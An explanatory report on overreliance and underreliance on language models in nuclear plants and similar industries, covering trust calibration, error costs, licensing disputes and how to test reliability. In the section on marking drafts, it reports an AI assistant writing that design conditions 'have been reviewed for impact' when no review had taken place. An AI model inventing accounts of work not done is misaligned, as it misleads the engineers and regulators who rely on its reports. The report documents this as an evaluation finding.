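# Misuse and disuse of language models in high-consequence industry, and how to measure them

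## What misuse and disuse of a language model mean in an industrial plant

Since about 2024, nuclear power plants have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the software behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly to find and summarise documents, draft text and answer technical questions. Some of the models' answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can contribute to an injury, a release of hazardous material or an unplanned shutdown. Staff can rely on an LLM more than it deserves, which automation researchers call misuse, or less than it deserves, which they call disuse. Few studies have directly examined misuse or disuse of LLMs in industrial work, and much of the vocabulary comes from research on older automation such as autopilots and alarms.

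An engineer in a plant's monitoring centre notices a bearing temperature slowly rising on one of the pumps that drive cooling water through the condenser. Instead of pulling the sensor trends and old work orders herself, she asks a language model whether the pump is healthy. The answer is that the pump is fine and that the readings fit fouling of the waterbox, the chamber where cooling water enters the condenser, with a citation to a work order from some years earlier. She can schedule a cleaning based on that answer, check the work order and the trends first, or ignore the answer and diagnose the pump herself. A failing pump keeps running if she acts on a wrong answer, and she spends an afternoon repeating the diagnosis if she ignores a correct one.

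The pump example is invented, but it resembles a use described in the literature. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review from Old Dominion University and Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the US government's nuclear energy laboratory, describes operators who query a plant's status by chat instead of collecting sensor readings by hand, and calls this a fundamental shift in how operators work. The review also points out that a user who does not notice an inaccurate answer may draw a wrong conclusion from it, while a user who does notice may trust the system less afterwards. The same flaw in a model can therefore lead to misuse by one engineer and disuse by another.

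### Why the answer can be wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time, each a probable continuation of the question and the text so far. This process does not use a pump's sensor readings or maintenance history, so the model can produce a fluent sentence about a bearing whether or not there is any basis for it. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the model's sources do not support.

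Plants are a difficult setting for a language model because staff use acronyms and equipment names that rarely appear in public text. Hallucination gets worse in fields that the training data cover thinly, as Reeves (2024) argued in *Improving Reliability of Large Language Models for Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics*.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval). Before the LLM answers, a separate search model finds relevant passages in the plant's own documents. The LLM receives these passages with the question and writes its answer from them, often with citations. The abstract of Reeves's presentation reports that retrieval can improve factual accuracy in specialised areas. It also gives the engineer source documents to read. But the search can return the wrong work order, or one that a later modification has made obsolete, and the LLM can misstate the right one. Yamani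 and colleagues add that a large volume of retrieved material can hide the important message.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliability, reliance

These four words are easy to run together, and most of the confusion about misuse starts there.

Trust is an attitude the user has. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still builds on, defines it as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust would hardly matter if the engineer could confirm the pump's condition at a glance, or if nothing depended on it.

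Reliance is whether an engineer accepts, checks or rejects the model's answer. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude, because trust does not always lead to reliance. Operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it. Their workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it. An engineer may also rely on an LLM she distrusts, for example by accepting its answer at the end of a shift because checking would take another hour.

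Trustworthiness consists of whatever properties of a model would justify trusting it. Yamani and colleagues note that researchers have not yet agreed on a full list of these properties; explainability is one candidate. The property people most often measure is reliability, the share of a model's answers on a defined task that are correct. Reliability can differ from task to task. An assistant might find the right procedure 98 times in 100 but name the right failure mode only 80 times in 100. It then has two reliabilities, and there is no sensible way to average them.

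Trust is calibrated when it matches the model's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the automation's capability. On the diagonal, the two match. Above it is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. They also define two other terms that suit LLMs rather well. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability changes trust only a little. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function instead of the whole system. An engineer who has the same moderate trust in everything the assistant does may look well calibrated on average while trusting its diagnoses too much and its document search too little.

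### Misuse and disuse

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on automation in general. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can show up as a failure to monitor the machine or as biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. They also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people working with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. A plant that installs an assistant and then removes the time its engineers had for checking would be a reasonable example of abuse.

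Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse, all from older automation. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Research on automation does not use "misuse" to mean deliberate harm, such as using a model to write malicious software, though AI policy often does.

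Lee and See compare trust with capability alone, but the definitions for industrial work must also include the stakes. A model that is right 95 times in 100 may be good enough for sorting reports about office furniture but nowhere near good enough for deciding that a pump can stay in service. Misuse is therefore relying on a model more than its reliability and the stakes justify, and disuse is relying on it less than they justify. Combining whether people rely on the model with whether they should gives four cases.

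| | The user relies on the model | The user refuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable enough for the task and its stakes** | Appropriate reliance | Disuse |
| **Not reliable enough for the task and its stakes** | Misuse | Appropriate refusal |

*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), an INL conference paper, identifies the same two errors for nuclear power, "misusing unreliable LLMs and disusing reliable LLMs". It proposes a method from psychology for comparing users' trust with the model's trustworthiness.

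The table shows reliance as all or nothing, which Lee and See concede is a simplification even for older automation. With an LLM, the middle option, checking, is probably the most important. An engineer who opens the cited work order before she acts is relying on the assistant to find the record and on herself to interpret it. Whether her caution is mild disuse depends on how long the check takes and what an error would do.

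### One wrong answer and a wrong policy

Accepting a single wrong answer is better called a "wrong acceptance" than "misuse", as people often call it, because it can happen even when the user's reliance is entirely justified. Suppose staff put 1,000 questions to a document-search assistant that is right 98% of the time, and accept every result without checking. They will make about 20 wrong acceptances. If the worst outcome is that someone opens the wrong procedure, sees the title and searches again, the policy of not checking is sound despite the 20 errors.

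An engineer can also misuse a model without accepting a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant diagnoses equipment correctly 80% of the time, a wrong diagnosis is costly, and an engineer acts on five diagnoses in a row without checking anything else. If the answers are independent, all five will be right about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even then, she has misused the model five times, and worse, she has come to believe from the results that the habit works.

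Like misuse, disuse has two levels, the single answer and the policy. Rejecting one correct answer is a needless rejection, and a cautious team will make some. Where errors are severe and checks take little effort, a policy that produces many needless rejections may be right. The policy becomes disuse when the lost time, or the faults that staff would have caught sooner with the model's help, outweigh the errors avoided.

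The distinction matters after an incident, when investigators look back from one bad answer and can easily conclude that whoever accepted it relied too much on the model. A plant that counted only the wrong answers people accepted could always improve its figures by telling them to stop using the model.

A bad policy can have causes other than misjudging the model. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a review of older automation, lists three causes: operators may not realise they have both an automated and a manual option, may misjudge the value of each, or may knowingly pick the worse one. Better information about an LLM's reliability would help mainly with misjudgements of value.

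### What makes the work high-consequence

An industry is high-consequence when an error in routine work can lead to injury, a release of hazardous material or a shutdown. Nuclear power uses defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure should cause an accident. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) explains that such principles require a high level of assurance for any new technology in plant operations, and that the opaque reasoning of LLMs conflicts with them.

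With defence in depth, one wrong answer from a language model will seldom get through every layer. But the layers protect only as long as they are independent. If an engineer drafts an assessment with an assistant and her reviewer checks it with the same assistant, those two layers are no longer fully independent.

Not everything in a nuclear plant is high-consequence. Plants log each problem in a condition report, and Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes reports on anything from broken office chairs to leaks and broken piping. The stakes depend on the task and hardly at all on the site, so a single rule for how far to trust "the AI" would suit a plant badly.

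### What plants use language models for

Document search is the most established use. Pacific Gas and Electric installed Neutron, a search and summary tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. According to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026), all 1,300 workers there had access by the autumn of 2025. A company executive said that a team of 12 typically takes 180 days to gather the documents for a safety-valve investigation, and would take 40 days with Neutron. This is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't measure how often the summaries are wrong.

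In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, defends the tool's safety by saying that workers can fall back on the old way of searching if it fails to find something. This works when workers can see the failure, but a plausible summary of the wrong document gives them no reason to fall back. The Markup adds that a faulty summary would not alter the underlying document, which is true and helps anyone who goes on to read it.

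In August 2026 the same company, together with industry bodies, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the US fleet. One of its two working assistants answers plain-language questions from regulatory and industry guidance, and the other searches records of past events at plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reported that a troubleshooting assistant, which is much closer to the case of the pump, was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. Uptake looks broad, since Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted.

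It is harder to tell whether tools for maintenance diagnosis are in service or still prototypes. Nuclearn (2026), a vendor, announced a product that combines sensor data, work history and procedures to help engineers diagnose equipment and manage alarms. The company says the product is live at several nuclear plants but does not name them.

INL's VIPER (Visualization for Predictive Maintenance Recommendation) has a much fuller public record. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a demonstration on the circulating water systems of two plant sites owned by the utility PSEG. VIPER's diagnoses come from conventional machine-learning models trained on sensor data, and the user can choose one of several models or combine their votes. The LLMs, added later, answer questions about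 the diagnosis, the data and the work orders. An engineer may therefore get a faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis, or a garbled explanation of a correct one. At the time of that report, VIPER was a research tool that utilities could license. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory that divides the work in a similar way, with physics-based models that find the fault and an LLM that explains it.

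Another INL system, MIRACLE, is often mentioned in the same discussions but should be considered separately. It processes condition reports, which a plant files by the hundreds each week and dozens of people review, according to R&D World's *Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries (MIRACLE)*. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) lists its methods as topic modelling, regression and similarity analysis, which are older techniques than LLMs. This difference affects measurement because a category assigned to a report is either right or wrong, while a paragraph from an LLM can contain both correct and incorrect statements.

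The remaining large use is licensing documents, for which people mostly describe LLMs as producing drafts. Microsoft described its drafting tool as "created for human refinement" in Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025). INL researchers have tried LLMs on applications for power uprates, which are requests to run a reactor at higher output. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (2025), a subject-matter expert who reviewed five use cases concluded that an LLM could produce the necessary technical information "in certain instances". By October 2026, Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at INL, was using AI every day. He told Cowboy State Daily, in *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), that it gets him perhaps 70 to 90% of the way on work such as regulatory and safety documents, and that the expert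 then has to check the result and take responsibility for it. His figure is an impression from practice, not a measurement of reliability. It also doesn't identify which parts of a draft need more work, so the expert has to read all of it.

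## Working out what each kind of error costs

Whether someone relies on a model too much or too little depends partly on the stakes, so the first step is to estimate the harm from each kind of error. One practical way is to trace a single answer from the screen into the plant. The harm from an error depends on who acts on the answer, which independent checks the answer still has to pass, how long a mistake can stay hidden, and what the worst credible outcome is.

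### Following a wrong answer into the plant

Suppose a maintenance planner asks an assistant to summarise ten years of work orders for a cooling-water pump, and the summary omits two earlier bearing failures. The planner then leaves a bearing inspection off the next job. The mechanics who open the pump may still notice the wear, and the vibration sensors work whatever the summary contains. If both checks fail, the omission can stay hidden for months, until the bearing fails. The worst credible outcome is that the plant loses the pump and has to cut its output. This would be expensive, but the checks are strong because they depend on the pump's physical condition rather than on anyone's reading of a text.

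Most checks on operating limits consist of people reading documents. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, INL researchers asked a small Microsoft model for the design pressure of the Farley plant's containment, the structure that should hold in radioactive material during an accident. The model answered 55 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), but the correct figure was 54. The search had found a generic document for plants of that type, in which 55 appeared in square brackets, probably as a placeholder for each plant's own value. Farley's own safety analysis report had the right number. The error is small, but it is in the unsafe direction because it makes the margin between the worst accident pressure and the design pressure look larger than it is.

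This error is also hard to see, because 55 looks just as plausible as 54. By contrast, anyone who works at a plant would spot the error in another test, where the model expanded MSLB ("main steam line break") as "minor stationary leak".

Nobody used the wrong pressure, but the process it would have gone through is well documented. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, explain that a US plant must assess every change to its procedures, tests or equipment under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 to determine whether it needs a licence amendment. If it does, the plant applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, whose reviewers can ask for more information before they approve anything. If it doesn't, the plant can go ahead without the NRC's prior approval. A wrong limit at this stage can escape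 a check, and it can also remove the NRC's review, because an engineer who overestimates the margin may conclude that no amendment is needed.

A wrong limit in an approved document can stay there for years, and other people will copy it. Containments are stronger than their design pressure, so an error of 1 psi would probably lead to a new analysis, and perhaps a shutdown during it, before it led to a release. A larger error could leave the plant with less protection than its safety analysis assumes, and this might go unnoticed until an accident. Larger errors are plausible. In Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a spokesperson for the US Department of Energy (DOE) said that an AI drafting tool still needed work on telling a parameter's safety limits, which staff must not exceed, from its operational ranges, where they normally keep it.

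The last check, the NRC's review, is changing. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, which ProPublica reported, found that over 400 people had left the agency since President Trump took office, with heavy losses in the teams that handle reactor safety. NRC slides list reviewing power uprate and licence renewal applications among the uses of generative AI. FedScoop reports that the agency's internal assistant, launched in August 2025, runs on an OpenAI model. Some people who draft safety documents also use OpenAI models, so the regulator's check may not be fully independent.

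### Following a needless rejection

Now suppose the summary of the pump's history is correct, but the planner distrusts it and reads all the work orders herself. She loses a couple of hours. If a colleague on the next shift needs the same history and also starts from scratch, the plant loses those hours again.

A model can cause a needless rejection by citing the wrong location for a correct answer. When the INL researchers reworded their question about Farley's containment, the model correctly answered 54 psig but cited Table 6.2-6 instead of page 6.2-6. An engineer who checks the table won't find the value there and may well reject the answer.

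The best figures on lost time come from drafting. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), an AI tool wrote one chapter of a safety analysis for an INL facility that will test small reactors. The nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter estimated that a draft like this would save about 50% of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. In the DOE demonstration that Nuclear News describes, Everstar's tool Gordian produced a 208-page licensing chapter in about a day, work that the DOE says would normally take a team four to six weeks. A team that refused a usable draft could thus lose weeks, but both figures probably overstate the loss. Nobody timed the work behind the 50% estimate, and the one-day figure excludes the checking and correction that follow.

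Needlessly rejecting a model's output can do much more harm than wasting time, so it isn't the minor error in every task. According to the DOE's spokesperson, Gordian could also point out missing or inconsistent information in the source documents that might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. An engineer who dismisses such a flag along with the rest of the draft leaves the inconsistency in place. Similarly, if the assistant correctly connects the pump's vibration pattern with an earlier bearing failure and the engineer ignores the warning, the pump fails just as it would have after a false all-clear.

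Staff may also abandon a tool after the plant has bought it. The plant can't recover the purchase price either way, so the loss that matters is the help staff no longer get. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, also at INL, argue that widespread adoption in nuclear power will need some form of explainability, to assure users that a particular answer is valid. But refusing to use a tool is sometimes sensible. The most advanced models that Mapes and colleagues tested typically took eight minutes per question, so an engineer who can look up a limit in five minutes loses nothing by ignoring them.

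Disuse leaves few records because the work still gets done. A wrong acceptance leaves a wrong number in a document, where someone may eventually find it. But when the planner rejects a correct summary and reads the work orders herself, she finishes a few hours late with a correct job plan that looks like any other. Nobody writes a condition report when an engineer doesn't ask the model a question. Usage logs can show that people have stopped asking, but not whether the answers would have been right. Even after a missed warning, investigators would find it only if they thought to check the chat history.

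### The incident record

From 2024 to 2026, no regulator or accident investigator appears to have publicly named an LLM's wrong answer as a cause of an accident or near miss in nuclear power, process plants, energy, transport or construction. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because an ordinary web search would miss most places where people would record them, such as a plant's internal condition reports.

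The nearest public cases come from aviation, and neither involves a worker who accepted a wrong answer. A fabricated "preliminary accident report" was circulating online within four days of the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025. The Air Current's *AI slop fills the information void of Air India crash investigation* (2025) noted that the report had the wrong date and arrival airport. The AI Incident Database's *AI-generated content fuels misinformation after Air India crash* (2025) lists the same episode. The report misinformed the public, but there is no sign that it changed a safety decision.

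The second case did affect safety work. People used AI tools to reconstruct cockpit audio from images that the US National Transportation Safety Board had released in its investigation of the crash of UPS Flight 2976. According to the OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), the board responded by suspending public access to its investigation files. The people involved acted deliberately and the result was accurate enough, so this is misuse only in the everyday sense. Both episodes reached public databases because they were already public, whereas an unnoticed wrong answer at work would not have been.

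Construction has a better model for recording such errors. CROSS (2026), a voluntary reporting scheme for structural safety, published a report from someone who had found a steel section with the wrong properties in structural analysis software. No LLM was involved, but the error closely resembles the 55 psig in that a trusted tool gave a plausible number. It came to light because someone checked and had somewhere to report it. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* names poor checking as a recurring theme in more than 1,000 published reports.

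Under-reporting would hide at least three kinds of LLM error. Staff may correct a wrong answer in time and see no reason to report it. They may report a wrong value without mentioning the model, so it looks like an ordinary human error. Other errors will remain unnoticed in documents.

Evidence from the general public suggests that the third kind could be large. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English-language conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Another AI model labelled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Only 12% of the failures were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. In one common pattern, which the researchers call the "confidence trap", the user wrongly accepts an answer that the model gave with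 complete confidence.

The 79% figure shouldn't be applied to a power plant. Most of the conversations consisted of a single question, so the user had no second message in which to object. In the longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. When Potts and Sudhof had 2026 models answer a sample of the same questions, failures became much rarer but most were still invisible. The test largely guaranteed that high share, because it used only single questions and nobody replied. In the most common pattern, the "walkaway", the user abruptly abandons the conversation. Some of those users had probably noticed the failure and gone elsewhere, but a reader of the log can't distinguish them from users who left believing a wrong answer. Even so, a plant that relies on complaints to find its errors will miss a good part of them.

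### The dispute over AI-drafted licensing documents

People disagree most openly about the consequences of the two kinds of error when it comes to licensing documents, in which a company explains to the regulator why its plant is safe. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues against using generative AI to produce these documents. It was written for the AI Now Institute, a policy research institute and frequent critic of AI companies.

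They argue that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. Those people do so by working through the hazards and comparing designs, and the licensing document records their reasoning. A company that has a model write the document could produce it without understanding the risk.

Guerra and Khlaaf also expect the text to contain errors that are hard to see, such as an omission or a misread dose limit in a passage that otherwise looks compliant. They doubt that expert review would catch these, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output over other information. They think a review careful enough to overcome this bias would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. The AI Now Institute has since gone further in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

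The laboratories and firms reply that the model only drafts and that experts stay in charge. The DOE's nuclear office told Nuclear News that it wants AI to write drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. A subject-matter expert compared the Gordian draft with a "Revision 0" document, a first issue still to be revised. In FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, says that experts are present throughout and always validate the output. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, told Cowboy State Daily that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits, and that the tool is "fantastic" when people use it carefully.

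Smith (2026) reports in *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* that the DOE says Gordian's outputs are computed and verified instead of inferred. This claim is hard to reconcile with the department's own account of a retrieval system that still confused safety limits with operational ranges.

INL's own evaluation supports the critics on errors. The reviewers whom Sinha Roy and colleagues consulted found a reactor power of 600 megawatts in the draft, although the facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. They also found descriptions of boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. The model was GPT-4o, an old one, and newer models did better in the same evaluation. The reviewers caught these errors, and the 600-megawatt figure was an obvious one. But the argument depends on the errors that reviewers miss, which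 this kind of review can't count.

The evidence on whether AI saves time is poor on both sides. Guerra and Khlaaf rely on a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, but that study covered software work with tools from early 2025. The estimate of a 50% saving comes from people who reviewed a draft and did not have to turn it into an approved document. It would be much more informative to time two teams, one with AI and one without, from the first page to approval, and then count the errors left in each document.

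The argument about understanding is the strongest of the three, since it would hold even if the model never made a mistake. Its critics worry about moving experts from writing to reviewing. The best reply is from INL's Jackson Harter, who told Cowboy State Daily that less time on drafting leaves more time to develop and test the safety measures themselves. If so, refusing the tool also reduces safety. But this depends on employers letting experts keep the saved time for that work, and the firms mostly advertise speed. Everstar (2026) describes its mission as cutting the cost of building American reactors by an order of magnitude. The AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms* records that Khlaaf has also criticised DOE slides that, in her reading, describe a future without human intervention. If experts did drop out, the main reply to her would no longer hold.

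A complete ban still seems too broad. The objection about understanding applies fully to the reasoning for why a plant is safe, but much less to a tool that searches a human-written draft for inconsistent numbers. In that case, people have already done the thinking, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

### Estimating the ratio

The cost ratio is the average cost of one wrong acceptance divided by the average cost of one needless rejection. A plant needs a separate ratio for each task, and can later use it to decide how suspicious users should be. Two short formulas cover most of what the traces show:

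cost of a wrong acceptance = F + q × L

cost of a needless rejection = T + m × W

F is the cost of finding and correcting the error, q is the chance that it gets past every check and does harm, and L is the loss if it does. T is the cost of doing the work again without the model. m is the chance that the rejected answer contained a warning that nobody else would give in time, and W is the resulting loss.

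The work-order summary illustrates the calculation, using invented figures. A wrong summary costs $300 to correct and has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a pump failure that costs $200,000, so a wrong acceptance costs $300 + $400 = $700 on average. Redoing a correct summary costs $200, and 1 in 1,000 summaries contains a warning that would have prevented the same failure, so a needless rejection costs $200 + $200 = $400 on average. Since a wrong acceptance costs slightly less than twice as much as a needless rejection, staff have little reason to fear one error much more than the other.

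For an operating limit, suppose that looking up the value by hand costs $400, missed warnings cost a negligible amount, and correcting a wrong limit costs $20,000. Each reviewer misses one error in ten, and one in ten of the errors that every reviewer misses leads to a shutdown of several weeks, which costs $50 million. The ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error then depends heavily on the number of reviewers.

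| Checks after the engineer accepts the answer | Chance of harm (q) | Cost of a wrong acceptance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plant reviewers and the NRC, all independent | 1 in 10,000 | $25,000 | about 60 |
| Two independent plant reviewers | 1 in 1,000 | $70,000 | 175 |
| Two plant reviewers who miss exactly the same errors | 1 in 100 | $520,000 | 1,300 |

The model and the engineer are the same in every row. Removing the NRC's review roughly triples the ratio. If the two remaining reviewers are also no longer independent, for instance because both use the same assistant, the ratio increases by a further factor of about seven.

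Rare disasters make the estimate even less certain, because no plant has enough experience with LLMs to tell a one in a million chance of disaster from a one in 100 million chance. If a wrong limit has a one in a million chance of contributing to a release that costs $100 billion, the expected cost of each wrong acceptance rises by $100,000, which more than doubles the middle figure. At one in 100 million, it rises by only $1,000.

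The ratio is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and should be given with a range. Asking reviewers, operators and maintenance planners separately for their figures helps, because the spread between them shows how much is guesswork. If the plant would make the same decision at both ends of the range, a rough ratio is good enough. If not, the number most worth measuring is usually the share of errors that reviewers miss. People who live near a plant would bear much of the cost of a release, so a company that counts only its own bills will get a ratio that is too low.

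## Measuring how reliable the model is at the task

The ratio between the two costs determines how often a model can be wrong before people should stop accepting its answers unchecked. To find out whether a particular model is good enough, the plant has to test it. The team collects questions from real work and has experts find the correct answers. It then asks the model the same questions, counts the errors and calculates how far off the count could be by chance.

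### Setting the exam

Because reliability differs from task to task, each exam should cover one narrow task, such as "finding the current value of an operating limit, with its unit, conditions and source". "Answering engineering questions" is too broad.

The exam must also cover the whole system that staff will use, because a different search method can change the result even when the LLM stays the same. Mapes and colleagues asked AiVA, an in-house INL assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for two design values for the machinery that moves the control rods at the Byron and Braidwood plants. AiVA gave both correctly with one search method and failed with another. This was only one question, but testing AiVA with one method and installing it with the other would have given a plant little evidence of the installed system's reliability.

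Search settings also affect what the model writes. Sinha Roy and colleagues varied them one at a time in their drafting tool, which cuts its source documents into overlapping passages. Without the overlap, the draft no longer reliably reached the later structures it was meant to describe. When they let in less relevant passages, the draft described many features that are common at nuclear facilities but were not clearly supported by this facility's documents. The team should therefore record every setting and keep it fixed until the exam is over.

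The questions should come from work that people at the plant do. If the assistant is already in use, a random sample from its log is much better than a list of examples from the vendor. Real questions contain acronyms and half-remembered equipment names, and some have no answer in the documents. The unanswerable questions should stay in the exam, because the correct response to them is to report that nothing was found. The log leaves out questions that staff have stopped asking it, so the team should also draw on older requests to the engineering and records departments.

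Hard questions can reveal how a model fails. Mapes and colleagues built one test around a single sentence from the Farley plant's power uprate application, which they picked because it contained facts likely to cause trouble for an LLM. They found four kinds of failure: the search returned the wrong document, the model repeated a mistake in its source, it answered from its training instead of the retrieved text, or it made something up. A test like this can't show how common each failure is. Rare but dangerous questions need to be sampled and reported separately, since a random sample of 300 might include only two or three of them.

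Two experts should look up each answer independently before they see the model's, so that a plausible wrong answer can't sway them. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous or the plant's documents may conflict. Sometimes a document is wrong. One model cited the wrong table for the design pressure of Farley's containment, a mistake it had copied from the plant's safety analysis report.

Having an LLM write the exam is much cheaper. Mapes and colleagues had one model extract three facts from each page of Farley's 150-page application and turn them into 450 questions. Other models answered the questions, and a separate one graded each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the extracted fact. AiVA had the highest average, 58.7, while repeating the question earned 5. Retrieval lowered AiVA's average to 52.7 with one search method and 46.3 with another. Unclear questions may account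 for some of the lost marks. For example, one asked which standard "the LEFM uncertainty calculation" followed, without naming the plant or explaining that an LEFM is a flow meter.

### Deciding what counts as an error

An average score of 58.7 could mean that 59% of the answers were perfect and the rest worthless, or that every answer was a little more than half right. An engineer would treat those two models very differently, so the team needs a rule for marking answers right or wrong, and should write it down before anyone sees the answers.

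For a short answer, the rule can require the right value, unit, conditions and source. The tolerance depends on how the answer will be used. In another test, Mapes and colleagues asked for containment design pressures, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high gave 60 psig for the Oconee plant instead of the correct 59. The tolerance for a design limit should be zero, though a lenient marker might accept 60 as rounding.

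"I don't know" needs its own category when answers are scored. A model gave this answer at Farley when the search had returned an irrelevant document. The engineer then has to look up the value herself, but the model hasn't given her a wrong one to accept. Counting the reply as an error would penalise the safest response available, while counting it as correct would reward a model that never answers. It is better to report both the share of questions the model answered and the share of those answers that were correct.

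Omissions are harder to mark. Sinha Roy and colleagues had three models write the same section on a test facility's major structures, and scored each version from 1 to 5 on four qualities. GPT-4o, working inside the drafting tool, averaged 2.5. It gave the containment's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the limit in the design document is 5,500. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5. Both were used as ordinary chatbots, so comparing them with GPT-4o mixes the effect of the model with that of the software around it. A perfect score on one section is also weak evidence of how well a model will write another.

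GPT-5.2 earned full marks for factual correctness even though it never mentioned the reactor protection system, which automatically shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The omission lowered its score on another criterion, but a reader who looked only at the factual score would have thought the section was fine.

One remedy is to mark an answer claim by claim. In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this for a retrieval system they built at Texas A&M University. They split each answer into separately checkable statements and compared the statements with experts' answers drawn from guidance on storing used nuclear fuel. Two of their measures, context precision and visual recall (which covers details in figures), stayed between about 85 and 98% as the collection grew from a few documents to hundreds. Commercial chatbots without the retrieval system produced markedly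 more hallucinations and citation errors. The result is encouraging, although the developers were testing their own product.

Scores for single claims look better than scores for whole answers. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Marking the claims in an answer also misses anything the answer leaves out. The experts should therefore list in advance what each answer must contain, such as the two earlier bearing failures in the pump's history. An answer then fails if any point that matters for safety is wrong or missing.

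Drafts can also err by reporting work that nobody has done. When Mapes and colleagues had AiVA draft a section of the Farley application, it wrote that the existing design conditions "have been reviewed for impact", but no such review had taken place. The sentence was normal for this type of document, so only someone who knew what work had been done could mark it wrong.

Automatic marking saves time but needs to be checked by people. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used a program to compare models' answers to general-knowledge questions with lists of accepted answers. A human check of 1,200 of the program's decisions found that it often marked correct answers wrong (a missed-match rate of 30.1%), mostly because the lists were incomplete or the answers too wordy. It seldom made the opposite mistake (1.3%). Cacioli reasonably argues that these errors hardly affect comparisons between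 his conditions. But a plant that used such a program to estimate a model's error rate would get a figure that was far too high, and might reject a good model.

### How many questions are enough

The containment test shows that a short exam can establish little. Mapes and colleagues asked five versions of OpenAI's models six questions covering 11 reactors. Three versions answered two correctly and one answered four. The fifth, o3-mini-high in "deep research" mode, answered all six correctly, which their report's summary describes as accuracy "as high as 100%".

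Suppose the model's true error rate is p and the answers are independent. The chance of n answers in a row without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is too rough for six answers, but the exact formula gives 39%. A model that was wrong more than a third of the time could therefore still have had a perfect score on this test. The model being tested soon gave a wrong answer, when the researchers added "in psig" to the question about Braidwood.

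To claim an error rate below 1%, a team needs about 300 answers without an error. If it finds errors, it needs more.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Answers needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 775 |

The team must set the number of questions before testing begins. If it tests 300, finds one error and keeps adding questions until the upper bound on the error rate drops below 1%, it gives the model several chances to pass, and the true confidence level is below 95%.

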